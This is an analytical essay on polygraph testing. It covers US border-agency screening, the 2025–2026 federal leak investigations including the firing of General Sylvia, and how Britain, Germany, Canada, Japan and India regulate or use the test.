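The Energy Department ended routine polygraph screening in 2006. In 2010, Congress ordered U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to test all applicants for its law enforcement jobs. Since 2025, several departments have also used the polygraph to find out which officials are talking to reporters. CBP wants to predict how applicants will behave over their careers, while leak investigators want people to disclose what they have already done.

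### What the federal rules allow

Because Congress exempted governments from its 1988 polygraph ban, agencies have wide freedom to use the test. The main rules they share are in *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets security clearance policy across the government. The directive allows but doesn't require agency heads to use the polygraph when deciding who may see classified information or hold a "sensitive position", meaning one whose occupant could do serious harm to national security.

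The basic polygraph test, called the counterintelligence scope test, covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unreported foreign contacts and misuse of government systems. An expanded scope test adds crime, drugs and lies on security forms. An agency can also give a specific issue test about a single concern, such as a suspected leak.

Examinees must sign a consent form before each session, but anyone who refuses the test without a reason the agency accepts may lose access to classified information. The National Center for Credibility Assessment audits each programme every two years, but the directive doesn't require agencies to measure how often their examiners are wrong.

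It also contains no rule on appeals or on whether a polygraph result alone may decide a case. According to ClearanceJobs (2018), a news site for people with security clearances, a companion directive bars agencies from denying or revoking a clearance on a "technical call" (the examiner's reading of the chart) without other significant information. Under a 1995 executive order, a person refused a clearance can generally ask for written reasons and a review.

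But an agency can stop processing an application without formally refusing it. A former CIA officer who oversaw staff vetting writes in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that he knows of agencies that halted clearances because applicants reacted strongly to questions about drugs or foreign contacts. In those cases, he writes, nobody documented any disqualifying conduct. He gives no numbers, so it is unclear how common this is.

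The directive also excludes criminal investigations and decisions about whether someone is suitable for a job. CBP uses its test largely to judge suitability, and an applicant rejected as unsuitable has no clearance decision to appeal.

### Customs and Border Protection

CBP had grown quickly, and Congress feared that drug cartels were getting their own people hired as border agents. The Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010 noted that police had arrested 129 of the agency's officials on corruption charges since 2003, and that CBP had given polygraph tests to fewer than 15 percent of applicants in 2009. The Act, which became law in January 2011, gave the agency two years to start testing all applicants for law enforcement posts.

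The arrests were a good reason to check applicants more carefully, but not evidence that a polygraph would have picked out the 129. Some of them may have been honest when they applied and taken their first bribe years later, in which case even a perfect lie detector would have passed them.

The Associated Press reported in January 2017 that about two-thirds of applicants to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) failed its polygraph test, more than double the average at eight other law enforcement agencies that supplied figures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2018 that the polygraph had the lowest pass rate of any step in CBP's hiring process. Rejected applicants, some of them veterans and police officers, complained that examiners had treated them as liars. CBP's defenders replied that the agency attracted many unsuitable people and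 that the test was screening them out as intended.

The failure rate fits both explanations. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 650 of them fail:

| | Many applicants are hiding something | Few applicants are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding something disqualifying | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, fail | 600 (80%) | 200 (80%) |
| Honest | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, fail | 50 (20%) | 450 (60%) |
| Total failures | 650 | 650 |

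In the first case the agency turns away 50 honest people, and in the second 450. Nobody could tell from the total which case was true without knowing how many applicants really were hiding something. Comparing CBP with other agencies doesn't settle it either, because CBP may attract different people, ask broader questions, set a stricter cut-off or reject more applicants before the polygraph. Similarly, a falling failure rate could mean that more honest people are passing or that more smugglers are.

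Admissions give the polygraph's defenders some support. In August 2017 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that between 2013 and 2016 CBP had spent about $5.1 million on more than 2,300 tests of people who had already admitted disqualifying conduct in the pre-test interview. He wanted examiners to stop after such an admission to save money. His finding is good evidence that many unsuitable people apply. But these applicants disclosed the facts before the examiner recorded any reactions to the test questions, so their cases don't show whether the charts are valid. Testing that would require examining the cases of applicants who failed and admitted nothing.

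In 2018 the inspector general examined complaints about the programme and called most of them ambiguous or unfounded. This is some reassurance about how examiners behaved but, like the lack of fines in Texas, it is little evidence of whether their verdicts were accurate.

CBP and Congress changed polygraph screening when the agency could not fill its posts. In December 2016 Congress allowed CBP to waive the test for some veterans who already had a high-level clearance. The House later voted to extend the waivers to certain police officers, but that bill did not become law. In 2017 CBP also tried a version of the Energy Department's screening technique, the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, with added questions about corruption. A 2025 budget law funded thousands more agents and officers, giving the agency another reason to want more applicants to pass.

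CBP's need for staff does not show that the old test was too strict, and the earlier arrests did not show that it worked. CBP could learn more by fully investigating a random sample of applicants who failed without admitting anything, and a similar sample of those who passed. If investigators found equally few problems in both groups, the polygraph charts would add little information. This study would miss secrets that leave no trace, but it would be much more informative than the failure rate.

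### Tests at Homeland Security and the FBI

*With polygraphs and probes, Trump administration chases even minor leaks*, a May 2025 Reuters report by Taylor, Hesson and colleagues, cites nine current and former federal employees who described a broad hunt for leakers. Six said that after unclassified information appeared in the press, managers at several agencies, including the departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Defense, told employees they would have to take polygraph tests. Four said that Homeland Security managers sometimes ordered tests merely because they suspected staff might be talking to reporters, and that these managers warned employees they could lose their jobs if they refused.

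In March 2025, details leaked of a meeting between Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, and Cameron Hamilton, then acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Two former FEMA officials told Reuters that the department gave lie detector tests to at least four attendees, including Hamilton. They also said that FEMA put a press officer on paid leave after an inconclusive result, although it was unclear whether that test concerned the meeting.

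White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt defended the policy, saying that President Trump "will not tolerate federal government employees leaking" to the media and that leakers should be held accountable. Four of the employees believed the investigations were also meant to get rid of people whom officials considered disloyal. They may be right, but they were describing other people's motives, and the polygraph is equally unreliable whatever the motive for using it.

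A test about unclassified leaks may also fall outside ODNI's directive, which covers only decisions about clearances and sensitive positions. Only other laws or the department's own rules would then limit such tests. One employee said Homeland Security made people sign agreements not to discuss their tests. Investigators sometimes need such secrecy to keep suspects from comparing questions, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to learn how many people failed and what happened to them.

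The evidence about the FBI is thinner. *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers* (Lyn, 2026) relays a report by the news channel MS NOW, whose unnamed sources said that the director, Kash Patel, had ordered tests of more than two dozen people, including current and former members of his security detail and computer staff. Patel was reportedly looking for the source of stories about his leadership. An FBI spokesman disputed other parts of the report but would not comment on whether Patel had ordered the tests. None of these accounts about Homeland Security or the FBI describes a test that identified a leaker.

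### Fifty members of the Joint Staff

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's team had considered wider polygraph testing at the Pentagon for some time. Salon's *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026), a hostile opinion article, recounts that in the spring of 2025 Hegseth's lawyer was involved in an attempt to test one of Hegseth's advisers, until the White House intervened. That October, the team proposed random tests for more than 5,000 people. In early summer 2026, investigators tested several dozen people, including some from Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East.

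During the war with Iran, newspapers reported that American forces were running short of interceptors and long-range missiles. In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which helps the country's most senior general plan operations. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, published in the New York Times, that investigators asked people whether they had disclosed classified information to the press and whether they had talked about munitions stocks. The article relied on unnamed officials, as did a similar CBS News report.

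The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, did not confirm the tests. The Straits Times' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over classified stockpiles leak* reports that he refused to discuss internal investigations but said protecting classified information was critical to the safety of American troops. An enemy could use accurate figures on missile stocks, so this justification is stronger than the one Homeland Security had for pursuing unclassified leaks.

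These tests resembled screening in two ways. Investigators tested dozens of people, apparently without a particular reason to suspect each one, and the question about disclosing classified information to the press could cover years of conversations. The tests also resembled specific-incident tests, for which the evidence is better than for screening, because investigators knew that somebody had leaked and could ask about leaking.

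If one of the 50 was the leaker and the other 49 were truthful, the strict cut-off in the National Research Council's 2003 example would give the leaker an 80 percent chance of failing and each truthful person a 16 percent chance. About eight truthful people would be expected to fail, and anyone who failed would have only about a one in eleven chance of being the leaker. Salon, using a false positive rate of 20 percent, estimates that ten truthful people would fail. The leaker may also not have been tested. Hindustan Times' *Lie detectors, 50 officials and a leak hunt* puts the Joint Staff at 1,500 to 2,000 people, and people elsewhere in the government presumably knew about the shortages too.

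### The dismissal of General Sylvia

Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of strategy, plans and policy, in late October 2026. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media* (2026) reports that Parnell announced the department had taken "necessary personnel action" after an inquiry by Air Force investigators and had referred the matter to the Justice Department. Parnell did not name Sylvia, but a defence official confirmed to the Washington Post that the announcement was about him.

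The known details of the polygraph come from unnamed officials and an internal report given to the news site Axios. According to the report, as quoted in *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026), Sylvia "had trouble passing multiple polygraph interviews". A US official told Caputo and Novelly that Sylvia had failed four tests and then acknowledged misconduct on video. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Daily Sabah's *US defense chief fires senior general over alleged classified leaks* put the number at three.

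*Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* (Caputo, 2026) adds that the video interviews lasted more than two hours in all. According to the internal report, Sylvia met a Wall Street Journal reporter at a diner and described American aid to Ukraine, using notes he had taken from a secret document. He also handed over his phone, from which he said he had deleted his messages with the reporter.

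Other accounts conflict with this one. Fakti.bg's *Gen. Brett Sylvia admitted to passing classified information on Ukraine and Iran* reports that two Pentagon officials, speaking to CBS News, disputed that Sylvia had passed on classified information, and that a colleague told the Washington Post he had repeatedly denied leaking, though he acknowledged contacts with journalists. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed* reports that people familiar with the case told the Post in November that he might have kept his remarks general to avoid disclosing secrets.

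The accounts may be compatible. Sylvia could have admitted the conversations while denying that he gave away anything classified, and the internal report records him as saying several times that he was comfortable with what he had told the reporter about Ukraine. If so, a question about leaking classified information would have been a poor one for him, since a reaction could have come from lying or from remembering the diner and wondering whether he had said too much.

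Four failed tests are weaker evidence of lying than they seem, because the tests are not independent. A truthful general who has failed once has more to fear the next time, and an examiner who knows about the first result may expect another failure. If the tests were independent, a truthful person with a 16 percent chance of failing each one would fail four in a row only about once in 1,500 times, but the actual chance is probably higher.

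If the internal report describes Sylvia's admissions accurately, they are better evidence than the polygraph charts, because investigators can check them against the secret document, the diner meeting and the reporter's articles. But the admissions don't show why he talked. He may have believed that the polygraph had exposed him, or he may have given in after repeated questioning.

The Pentagon has identified an alleged leaker. By mid-November the government had not charged him, although the Post reported that the military was preparing a case. The published accounts focus on Ukraine and Iran more broadly, and only a source's description of a separate legal analysis connects him with the munitions stocks that investigators had asked the Joint Staff about in August.

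Lawyers quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* (2026) thought department officials might have broken the law by telling reporters about Sylvia's polygraph results. The public learned that he had failed, but not how many of his colleagues had also failed or what questions he had answered.

Investigators can also find suspected leakers through ordinary evidence. In October the FBI arrested a government contractor whom prosecutors accuse of giving defence secrets to a romantic partner. Townhall's *FBI Arrests Government Contractor Over Alleged Leaks of Classified Defense Information* (2026) describes a criminal complaint that cites their relationship and the partner's public claim to have published reporting based on classified assessments. The contractor is presumed innocent, and his lawyers can challenge each piece of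 this evidence in court, whereas Sylvia's lawyers could hardly challenge a polygraph chart that nobody has released.

### The warning at the Justice Department

In November 2026 the Justice Department's search for leakers extended to the administration's own political appointees. The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* relays a Bloomberg report that Jordan Fox, chief of staff to Attorney General Todd Blanche, called together appointees from the department's leadership offices. She reportedly told them that one of them was a leaker, gave that person 48 hours to confess, and said that those who did not come forward could face polygraph tests.

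Emily Covington, a department spokeswoman, defended the warning, saying that leaks about investigations could endanger the public and hamper prosecutions, and that people who undermined the department's mission "should be put on notice". The reported warning was a threat to use the polygraph, and the account names no one who confessed or took a test.

A threat of this kind can work even when no polygraph is present. People familiar with the Joint Staff tests also told the New York Times that investigators seemed to want to deter leaks as well as solve one. It is doubtful that this worked well. In late October Reuters reported an internal military estimate that replacing the munitions used against Iran would cost more than $29 billion, and Bloomberg soon obtained an account of Fox's meeting. Someone may have authorised the disclosure to Reuters, and there might have been more leaks without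 the tests, but officials were still talking to reporters.

### Predicting conduct and drawing out disclosures

CBP needs its test to predict how applicants will behave once hired. To find out whether applicants who lie about drugs are more likely to take bribes at the border, it would have to track its hires for years and compare their conduct with their polygraph charts. A confession helps CBP reject the applicant who made it, but doesn't help it decide what to do with the many who fail without confessing.

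A leak investigator can manage with a less accurate test because he is asking about something that has already happened. If the pressure of the test makes the right person disclose it, he may be able to confirm the story from phone records or documents. The test's accuracy begins to matter when he treats a reaction as grounds for punishment, or stops looking because someone passed, as the CIA's investigators partly did with Ames.

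Pressure also affects people who have leaked nothing. One Homeland Security employee told Reuters that they resigned when asked to take a test because they feared a false accusation. The department lost that employee without conducting the test, and the resignation did not show who had been talking to the press.

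## How other countries decided

Governments outside the United States had access to the same polygraph research, and some commissioned their own reviews. They still reached different decisions, partly because they asked different questions. A court needs to know whether a test result would help it reach the right verdict, while a probation service may only care whether the test makes people talk.

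### Britain's trial on intelligence staff

In November 1982 a British court convicted Geoffrey Prime of spying for the Soviet Union. He had worked at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, from 1968 to 1977. Officials reviewed his security clearance four times while he was spying and never doubted him. In 1973 he confessed to his wife, who told a friend. Prime had named this friend as a reference, and she assured the vetting officer that she knew of no reason to distrust him.

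Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher asked the Security Commission, a panel that included two judges and a general, what should change. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the panel thought the polygraph was the only measure that could be said with any confidence to have been capable of protecting GCHQ from Prime, because it would have deterred him from applying or could have exposed him. This was optimistic, since Larry Chin had passed a CIA polygraph test in 1970 while spying for China, though nobody in London or Washington knew that yet.

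The panel recommended a trial in the intelligence agencies, with safeguards that American agencies often lacked. Examiners would ask only about matters such as approaches by hostile intelligence services, not about drugs, sex or money. Nobody would lose a clearance over a bad result unless another source confirmed it.

That December a member of Parliament asked Thatcher to reconsider, because the US Office of Technology Assessment had just found little support for screening. She refused, saying in a reply also recorded in Hansard (1983) that new evidence for or against the polygraph did not remove the need for a trial. She hoped that penalties for refusing the test would not arise, since "no loyal servant has anything to fear", though that office's review had found that about one innocent person in five failed the test in real investigations.

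The trial was meant to test whether screening was feasible. It could show whether staff would cooperate and how long the sessions took, but not whether examiners caught spies, because nobody knew which staff, if any, were spying.

Criticism grew while the trial was under way. Statewatch's *The Implications for Industrial Relations and Employment* (1991) summarises a 1985 report by a House of Commons committee, which thought the polygraph might help to investigate specific incidents but called its general use by employers undesirable and unreliable. The committee still wanted it evaluated for national security. *The Use of the Polygraph with Sex Offenders in the UK* (Wilcox and Gray, 2012) recounts that in 1986 the British Psychological Society, Britain's main professional body for psychologists, concluded that the polygraph did not meet the standards required for scientific acceptance.

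By then, examiners had tested staff of the security service and senior staff of GCHQ. Before extending the trial to a random sample of GCHQ employees, the government asked A. B. Levey, a psychologist at the Medical Research Council, to review the literature. He looked at 372 papers and analysed 100 in detail. He concluded that the polygraph was probably incapable of high accuracy in screening, and that people trained to beat it would have a good chance of succeeding. Thatcher announced in December 1988 that the trial would go no further (Hansard, 1988). The Security Commission agreed, but did not want to rule out the polygraph permanently.

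Six months earlier, the US Congress had banned most testing by private employers but let the government continue. Britain ended its government tests without banning private ones. Levey and the American reviewers had reached similar conclusions about screening, so the science alone can't explain the difference. The CIA had tested its staff for forty years and believed the tests had produced important admissions. The British agencies had only a recent trial to give up. The commission also cited evidence from the agencies' directors when it agreed to stop the tests. The government did not publish that evidence, so Levey's review may not have been the only reason.

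### From detecting lies to collecting disclosures

In the late 1990s, British therapists and probation officers became interested in another American use of the polygraph. Many American programmes for convicted sex offenders used regular polygraph tests to learn about past offences and risky behaviour. Offenders have reasons to hide both, and a probation officer who sees a man for an hour can't easily find out what he did during the rest of the week.

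Early British trials produced striking results. Wilcox and Gray describe one from 2000 with 14 men who had already spent an average of 141 hours in group treatment. Officials knew of an average of 48 victims per man. After one polygraph session, the men acknowledged an average of 186, including victims of offences without physical contact, such as voyeurism. With only 14 men, one or two who reported very large numbers of victims could account for much of the increase, and Wilcox and Gray don't say how many of the additional victims anyone traced.

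Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist at Newcastle University, then ran a larger trial with 347 volunteers. Supervising officers reported new disclosures relevant to risk in 70 percent of first tests. In areas without the polygraph, only 14 percent of officers reported any. The odds of a relevant disclosure were 14 times higher for the tested men.

The British Psychological Society reviewed the evidence again in 2004 and hardly changed its view of the polygraph's validity. Mind Hacks' *Polygraph hacking* (2005) quotes the society's report, in which examiners using comparison question tests judged more than 26 percent of innocent suspects to be lying. The report also describes how Floyd Fay, an American wrongly convicted of murder after failing a polygraph test, taught 27 fellow prisoners who admitted their guilt to him how to beat the test. After about 20 minutes of instruction, 23 of them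 passed. Fay ran this experiment himself without a comparison group, but men who are tested every few months have more than 20 minutes to prepare.

However, the society accepted that there was growing evidence that the polygraph encouraged sex offenders to disclose information that could help those who supervise and treat them. The government built its case on this. In 2013 the justice minister Jeremy Wright told Parliament that the programme was "less about detecting lies and more about gathering useful information". The Labour Party had promised compulsory lie detector tests in its 2005 election manifesto, and the Offender Management Act 2007 allowed them (Marshall and Thomas, *Polygraphs and sex offenders*, 2015).

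The Act applies to people released from prison "on licence", meaning that they serve the rest of their sentence in the community under conditions. At first it covered adults sentenced to at least a year for a sexual offence. Prosecutors may not use what an offender says in a session as evidence against him in a criminal trial. He cannot go back to prison merely for failing the test, but he can for refusing to take it or for disclosing that he has broken another condition. If he fails and discloses nothing, his probation officer may supervise him more strictly, even though the result could be a false positive.

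### What the compulsory pilot measured

Before the government introduced the tests nationally, it ran a pilot in the East and West Midlands from April 2009. *The evaluation of the mandatory polygraph pilot* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2012), conducted by the University of Kent, compared 332 offenders in the pilot regions with 303 in Yorkshire and the North West, where nobody took the test. The groups were similar in the characteristics most likely to distort the comparison, although the researchers could not assign people to them at random.

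The researchers telephoned each offender's probation officer every three months to ask about "clinically significant disclosures", meaning new information from the offender that changed his supervision, treatment or risk assessment. More than 99 percent of the officers responded, whereas in Grubin's trial officers had failed to return forms for about half of the tested men.

| | Tested | Not tested |
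|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 332 | 303 |
| Made at least one disclosure | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| Average disclosures per offender | 2.60 | 1.25 |

The tested offenders made about twice as many disclosures, and the difference remained after Gannon and colleagues allowed for the time each man had been under supervision. Officers rated the extra disclosures about as serious as those of the untested group. They also acted on them more often, for example by tightening controls or warning a third party. The pilot is good evidence that the programme gave probation officers useful information, at an estimated £556 for each extra disclosure.

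The compulsory trial also gives reason to doubt the voluntary trial's result. REF's *Introduction of a policy of mandatory polygraph assessment of high-risk sex offenders*, a case study from the exercise in which British universities document the effects of their research, describes the two trials' outcomes as similar. The share of tested men who made disclosures was similar, at 70 percent in the voluntary trial and 76.5 percent in the compulsory one, but the share of untested men who did so rose from 14 to 51 percent. The odds of disclosure were therefore about 3 times higher for tested men than for untested men in the compulsory trial, compared with 14 times higher in the voluntary trial. The trials counted disclosures over different periods, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the missing forms and the use of volunteers probably made the polygraph look more effective than it was.

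The pilot did not measure accuracy, because the researchers had no independent record of who was lying. *An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK*, the journal version of the study, reports that about a third of offenders failed their first test and about a fifth failed their second. Like the failure rates among applicants to the American border agency, these rates alone don't show how many people were lying.

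Offenders who failed the first test made more disclosures than those who passed. The test may have identified men who were hiding something, but a man who is told he failed also has a reason to offer an explanation, even if the result was wrong. Some of these explanations may be untrue. In an earlier survey of tested sex offenders, 9 percent said they had made a false disclosure.

The pilot also cannot separate the effect of the polygraph from that of the interview. The tested men had a long session with a trained stranger, while the others had only their usual supervision. Marshall and Thomas note that many disclosures came before the recording began, and that offenders made them because they believed so strongly in the machine. An inert machine might have been as effective, as in the bogus pipeline experiments. To separate the two effects, the ministry would have needed a third group given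 the same interview without a polygraph.

The count also depended on the officers, who knew which offenders took the test. A disclosure counted only if it changed how the officer handled the case. An officer who takes a remark more seriously because it came from a polygraph session will therefore report more disclosures, even if tested offenders reveal no more than untested ones.

Policy@Manchester (2014) objected that counting disclosures avoids the critical question of whether the tests reduce reoffending. This is a fair criticism of the policy, but the question would have been hard to answer in the pilot. Wilcox and Gray cite research in which 13.7 percent of sex offenders committed another known sexual offence within five or six years. The pilot evaluation lasted less than two years, so it would have recorded few such offences in either group. A longer comparison could have found an effect,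 but after the tests became national in 2014, there were no regions without them to compare. The government could have kept a comparison group for a few years by introducing the tests later in some regions.

### Terrorism and domestic abuse

In 2021, Parliament extended compulsory testing to people convicted of terrorist offences, whom the pilot had not studied. For the official evaluation, *The use and operation of counter-terrorism polygraph examinations*, researchers interviewed examiners and probation staff and asked police, psychologists and policy officials for their views. These people can say whether the sessions run smoothly and the reports are useful, but they can't tell whether an offender who passed has given up contact with extremists unless someone is watching him.

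The government also obtained powers to test high-risk domestic abuse offenders. In the Home Office's *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet* (2020), an official says that information from tests on sex offenders had in many cases helped to protect children and vulnerable people. By then examiners had given more than 7,000 tests. But domestic abuse offenders may have different things to hide, such as threats to a former wife, and the pilot gives no disclosure rate for this group.

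The present law, *Application of polygraph condition*, also covers some people whose sentence for a sexual offence has ended but who are still serving one for another crime. In May, Ashcroft (2026), a commercial examiner, reported in the blog post *Government Extends Polygraph Testing to Certain High-Risk Offenders* that the government had confirmed a further extension. Officials' best estimates for one expansion of the programme were £3.0 million to train and check new examiners and £3.5 million to carry out the tests. The government re-issued its operating rules, HMPPS's *Polygraph Examinations* (2021), on January 8, 2026. They cover sexual, terrorist and terrorist-connected offences.

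British police cannot legally force anyone to take the test, but some use it on people who agree. Hertfordshire police tried it in 25 investigations of suspected sex offenders before deciding whether to charge them. Marshall and Thomas doubt that agreeing is always a free choice. A suspect who declines may attract extra attention, and Grubin has written that failure to cooperate with supervision can be a sign of risk. But an innocent person might decline because they have read about false positives.

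### Germany changes its reason

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) first ruled on the polygraph, which records responses a person can't control, such as sweating, in 1954. It barred police and courts from using the test in criminal cases, even if the accused asked for it, and cited the constitution's protection of human dignity. Austria's supreme court (OGH) relied on that ruling in 1977 and likewise reasoned that the test violates the accused's freedom to form and exercise his will, whether or not he consents.

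This argument doesn't depend on the lie detector's accuracy. If anything, a perfect one would intrude more than a poor one, because it would reveal more. But to protect an innocent defendant's dignity, the ruling also kept him from using a test he wanted to take.

On December 17, 1998, the BGH (1998) abandoned that position and held that a voluntary polygraph test does not violate the constitution, but it still excluded the results. German criminal courts generally have to hear relevant evidence that a party requests, but they may refuse evidence that is wholly unsuitable. According to a later ruling by another BGH panel, the 1998 judges put both the comparison question test and the concealed information test in that category.

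Better research could in principle change this conclusion, unlike the 1954 one. In practice, the judges have not changed their position. *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel*, a commentary on a 2010 decision, reports that the court refused a defendant's request for a voluntary test at public expense. The court added that its objections to the comparison question test would stand in full even if a result had slight value as evidence.

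The concealed information test has a separate weakness at trial. By then the accused has usually learned the details of the crime from the police, his lawyer and the case file, so he may recognise the right answer even if he is innocent.

### Canada leaves credibility to judge and jury

The Canadian Supreme Court rejected polygraph evidence without deciding whether the test works. In *R. v. Phillion* (1977), a man who had withdrawn his confession did not testify but offered evidence that he had passed a polygraph test. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Admissibility of polygraph test results as evidence in Canada courts* explains that the judges excluded the result as hearsay and "self-serving, second-hand evidence".

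Ten years later, in *R. v. Béland*, two co-defendants who had testified asked to reopen their defence so that they could take polygraph tests. The court ruled five to two that such evidence was inadmissible. It relied on existing rules of evidence, which Legal Line lists in *Are polygraph tests admissible in Canada?* One of them forbids "oath-helping", which is calling a witness only to vouch for another witness's truthfulness. In *Le polygraphe*, Galianos (2017) states the principle that a polygraph result is an examiner's opinion and must not replace the judge and jury in deciding whom to believe.

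These rules would keep out even a perfect lie detector, as would Judge McCoy's view that credibility was for Frye's jury to decide. There is a sensible argument for caution even with such a device, because a chart that correctly showed a witness to be honest might also persuade a judge that she was accurate. The Provincial Court of British Columbia points out that a witness can be sincere and wrong, because people fill gaps in their memory without noticing.

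None of these reasons applies to detectives, and Canadian police still use the polygraph in investigations, as American police did after *Frye*.

### Japan tests for knowledge of the crime

Japanese police adopted the American instrument in 1953, starting with one of Keeler's models, and Japanese manufacturers were making their own within two years. But the police now use it differently. Kobayashi, Yoshimoto and Fujihara (2009), in *The contemporary situation of field polygraph tests*, report that examiners always use the concealed information test. According to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (2019), a review from the national police science institute, Japan is the only country that applies this test widely in criminal investigations.

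Suppose a killer strangled his victim with a scarf and the police have kept this secret. The examiner asks a suspect whether the killer used a belt, a rope, a necktie, a scarf or a cable. An innocent suspect has no reason to react most strongly to the scarf, so he has about a one in five chance of doing so. If the examiner asks five such questions about different details, the chance that an innocent suspect reacts most strongly to the right answer every time is one in 3,125. Fear of the police does not change these odds if it affects his reactions to all the answers equally.

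The guilty knowledge test protects innocent people better than the comparison question test does. In the British Psychological Society's 2004 review, examiners wrongly judged only 4 percent of innocent suspects to have guilty knowledge, but they identified only 59 percent of the guilty ones. A killer who panicked may not remember what he picked up, and the test fails altogether if a newspaper has printed the details. It also can't distinguish the killer from a witness who found the body.

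Japanese examiners sometimes use the test to look for facts the police don't have. If a body is missing, the examiner can name several places and see which produces the strongest reaction. The result may be wrong, but the police can check it by searching that place. If they find the body, they have evidence that doesn't depend on the test.

The accuracy figures may not transfer directly to this work. *The Concealed Information Test in the Laboratory Versus Japanese Field Practice* (2015) describes important differences in how laboratory researchers and Japanese examiners design the test, analyse the data and state their conclusions. In *Accuracy of Concealed Information Test as a Memory Detection Technique*, Ogawa, Matsuda and Tsuneoka (2013) staged a mock theft and randomly chose which volunteers learned the details. The examiner did not know who they were, so suspicions about particular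 volunteers could not affect the verdict. But a volunteer who has just learned a detail will probably remember it better than a burglar arrested months later.

About 100 examiners did this work in 2011. They were technical staff in the police forces' forensic laboratories, not police officers, and they also did research. Japanese courts can hear their findings. In 1968 the Supreme Court accepted polygraph reports as evidence in a case where the defence had consented. If a chart suggests that a suspect knew about the scarf, the judges still have to decide how he knew.

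### India lets suspects refuse

In June 2008 a court in Pune, India, convicted a student named Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic. Part of the evidence was a recording of her brain's electrical activity, made with electrodes on her scalp. She sat silently while investigators read out first-person statements about the crime, such as one about buying the poison. The test's developer claimed that it could distinguish the memory of doing something from the knowledge that it had happened. The judge accepted the recording as evidence that Sharma had taken part in the murder and sentenced her to life in prison. A higher court later released her on bail while she appealed.

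The developer's claim was much bolder than the one behind the Japanese test. An innocent suspect could form vivid memories of the story from a detective's questions, a newspaper report or imagining the accusation. Independent scientists needed to show that the test could tell these memories from the memory of a murder, and they had not done so when the court relied on it.

Two years later, the Supreme Court of India considered such tests in appeals by other people. Its ruling in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010) covered the polygraph, a related brain test, and narcoanalysis, in which investigators question a drugged suspect. According to Slaw's *India's Supreme Court Rules Against Involuntary Tests* (2010), the judges held that forcing anyone to take these tests violates the right against self-incrimination and the due process that the state owes before restricting personal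 liberty.

The police may still test a suspect who agrees. The result is not evidence, but a court may admit evidence that the police find with its help. If a suspect tells the examiner where he threw the knife and officers find it there, prosecutors may use the knife against him. This distinction is sensible because a laboratory can test the knife for blood even if the polygraph doesn't work. Under this rule, the Pune court could not have relied on Sharma's brain recording, even though she had consented to it.

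The protection depends on whether the suspect consents freely. A suspect in a police cell may believe that refusing will make him look guilty, and the officers who want the test are the ones holding him. The court tried to limit this pressure with guidelines that require a magistrate to record the suspect's agreement.

### Is the polygraph uniquely American?

Japanese police have used the polygraph for more than seventy years, Canadian police use it too, and British law compels thousands of released prisoners to take it. An article quoting Alder had a headline saying that America is the only country that embraced the lie detector, which is wrong if it means that other countries don't use it. CREST, a British centre for security research, says that testing may sound too "American" to some people, although several countries use it.

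The headline is more accurate about screening, because no programme described here resembles the mass testing of American job applicants in the 1980s. Britain tests convicted offenders, and Japan tests people in connection with a particular crime.

Even countries that set their own polygraph policy took much of the method from the United States. GCHQ ordered its machines from an American manufacturer. A Ministry of Justice job description requires British probation examiners to follow the rules of the American Polygraph Association. South Yorkshire police at first planned to send officers to Texas for ten weeks of training. A country that adopts the test in this way also accepts the profession's view of what counts as a good examination.

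### Explaining the differences

| Country | Who tests whom | Use of the result | Main reason for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Probation examiners test released offenders | Supervision, but not criminal trials | The tests produce disclosures |
| Germany | A defendant may arrange a voluntary test | None in criminal trials | The evidence is unsuitable |
| Canada | Police test suspects | Investigation, but not trials | Judge and jury decide credibility |
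| Japan | Police laboratory staff test suspects | Investigation and sometimes trials | The test looks for knowledge of the crime |
| India | Police test suspects who consent | Finding other evidence | Nobody must incriminate himself |

Court procedure only partly explains these decisions. Canadian judges say they exclude the polygraph to protect the jury's role, but German courts, which have no juries, exclude it too. Police in the United States, Canada and Britain can all use it, although trial courts there normally refuse the results. But procedure may affect which technique the police choose. Where a confession is admissible and the polygraph chart is not, examiners have a strong reason to concentrate on getting confessions. Japanese examiners may have to defend the result itself, which gives them a reason to prefer a test that rarely accuses the innocent.

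Labour law and unions don't fully explain the difference between countries either. Hansard (1985) records that British officials met the civil service unions twice before the GCHQ trial. But the government had banned unions from GCHQ in January 1984 and went ahead with the tests anyway, so union resistance can't have ended them almost five years later. In the United States, Congress protected private employees only after employers had been testing them for decades. The law changed who could be tested, but it doesn't explain why American employers wanted the polygraph so much more than employers elsewhere did.

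Alder's account of corrupt local police forces helps explain why the polygraph spread first in the United States. It explains less about Japan, where a national institute trains the examiners and they work in police laboratories. That arrangement probably made it easier to adopt one technique nationwide than in the United States, where a police chief could hire whichever examiner he liked.

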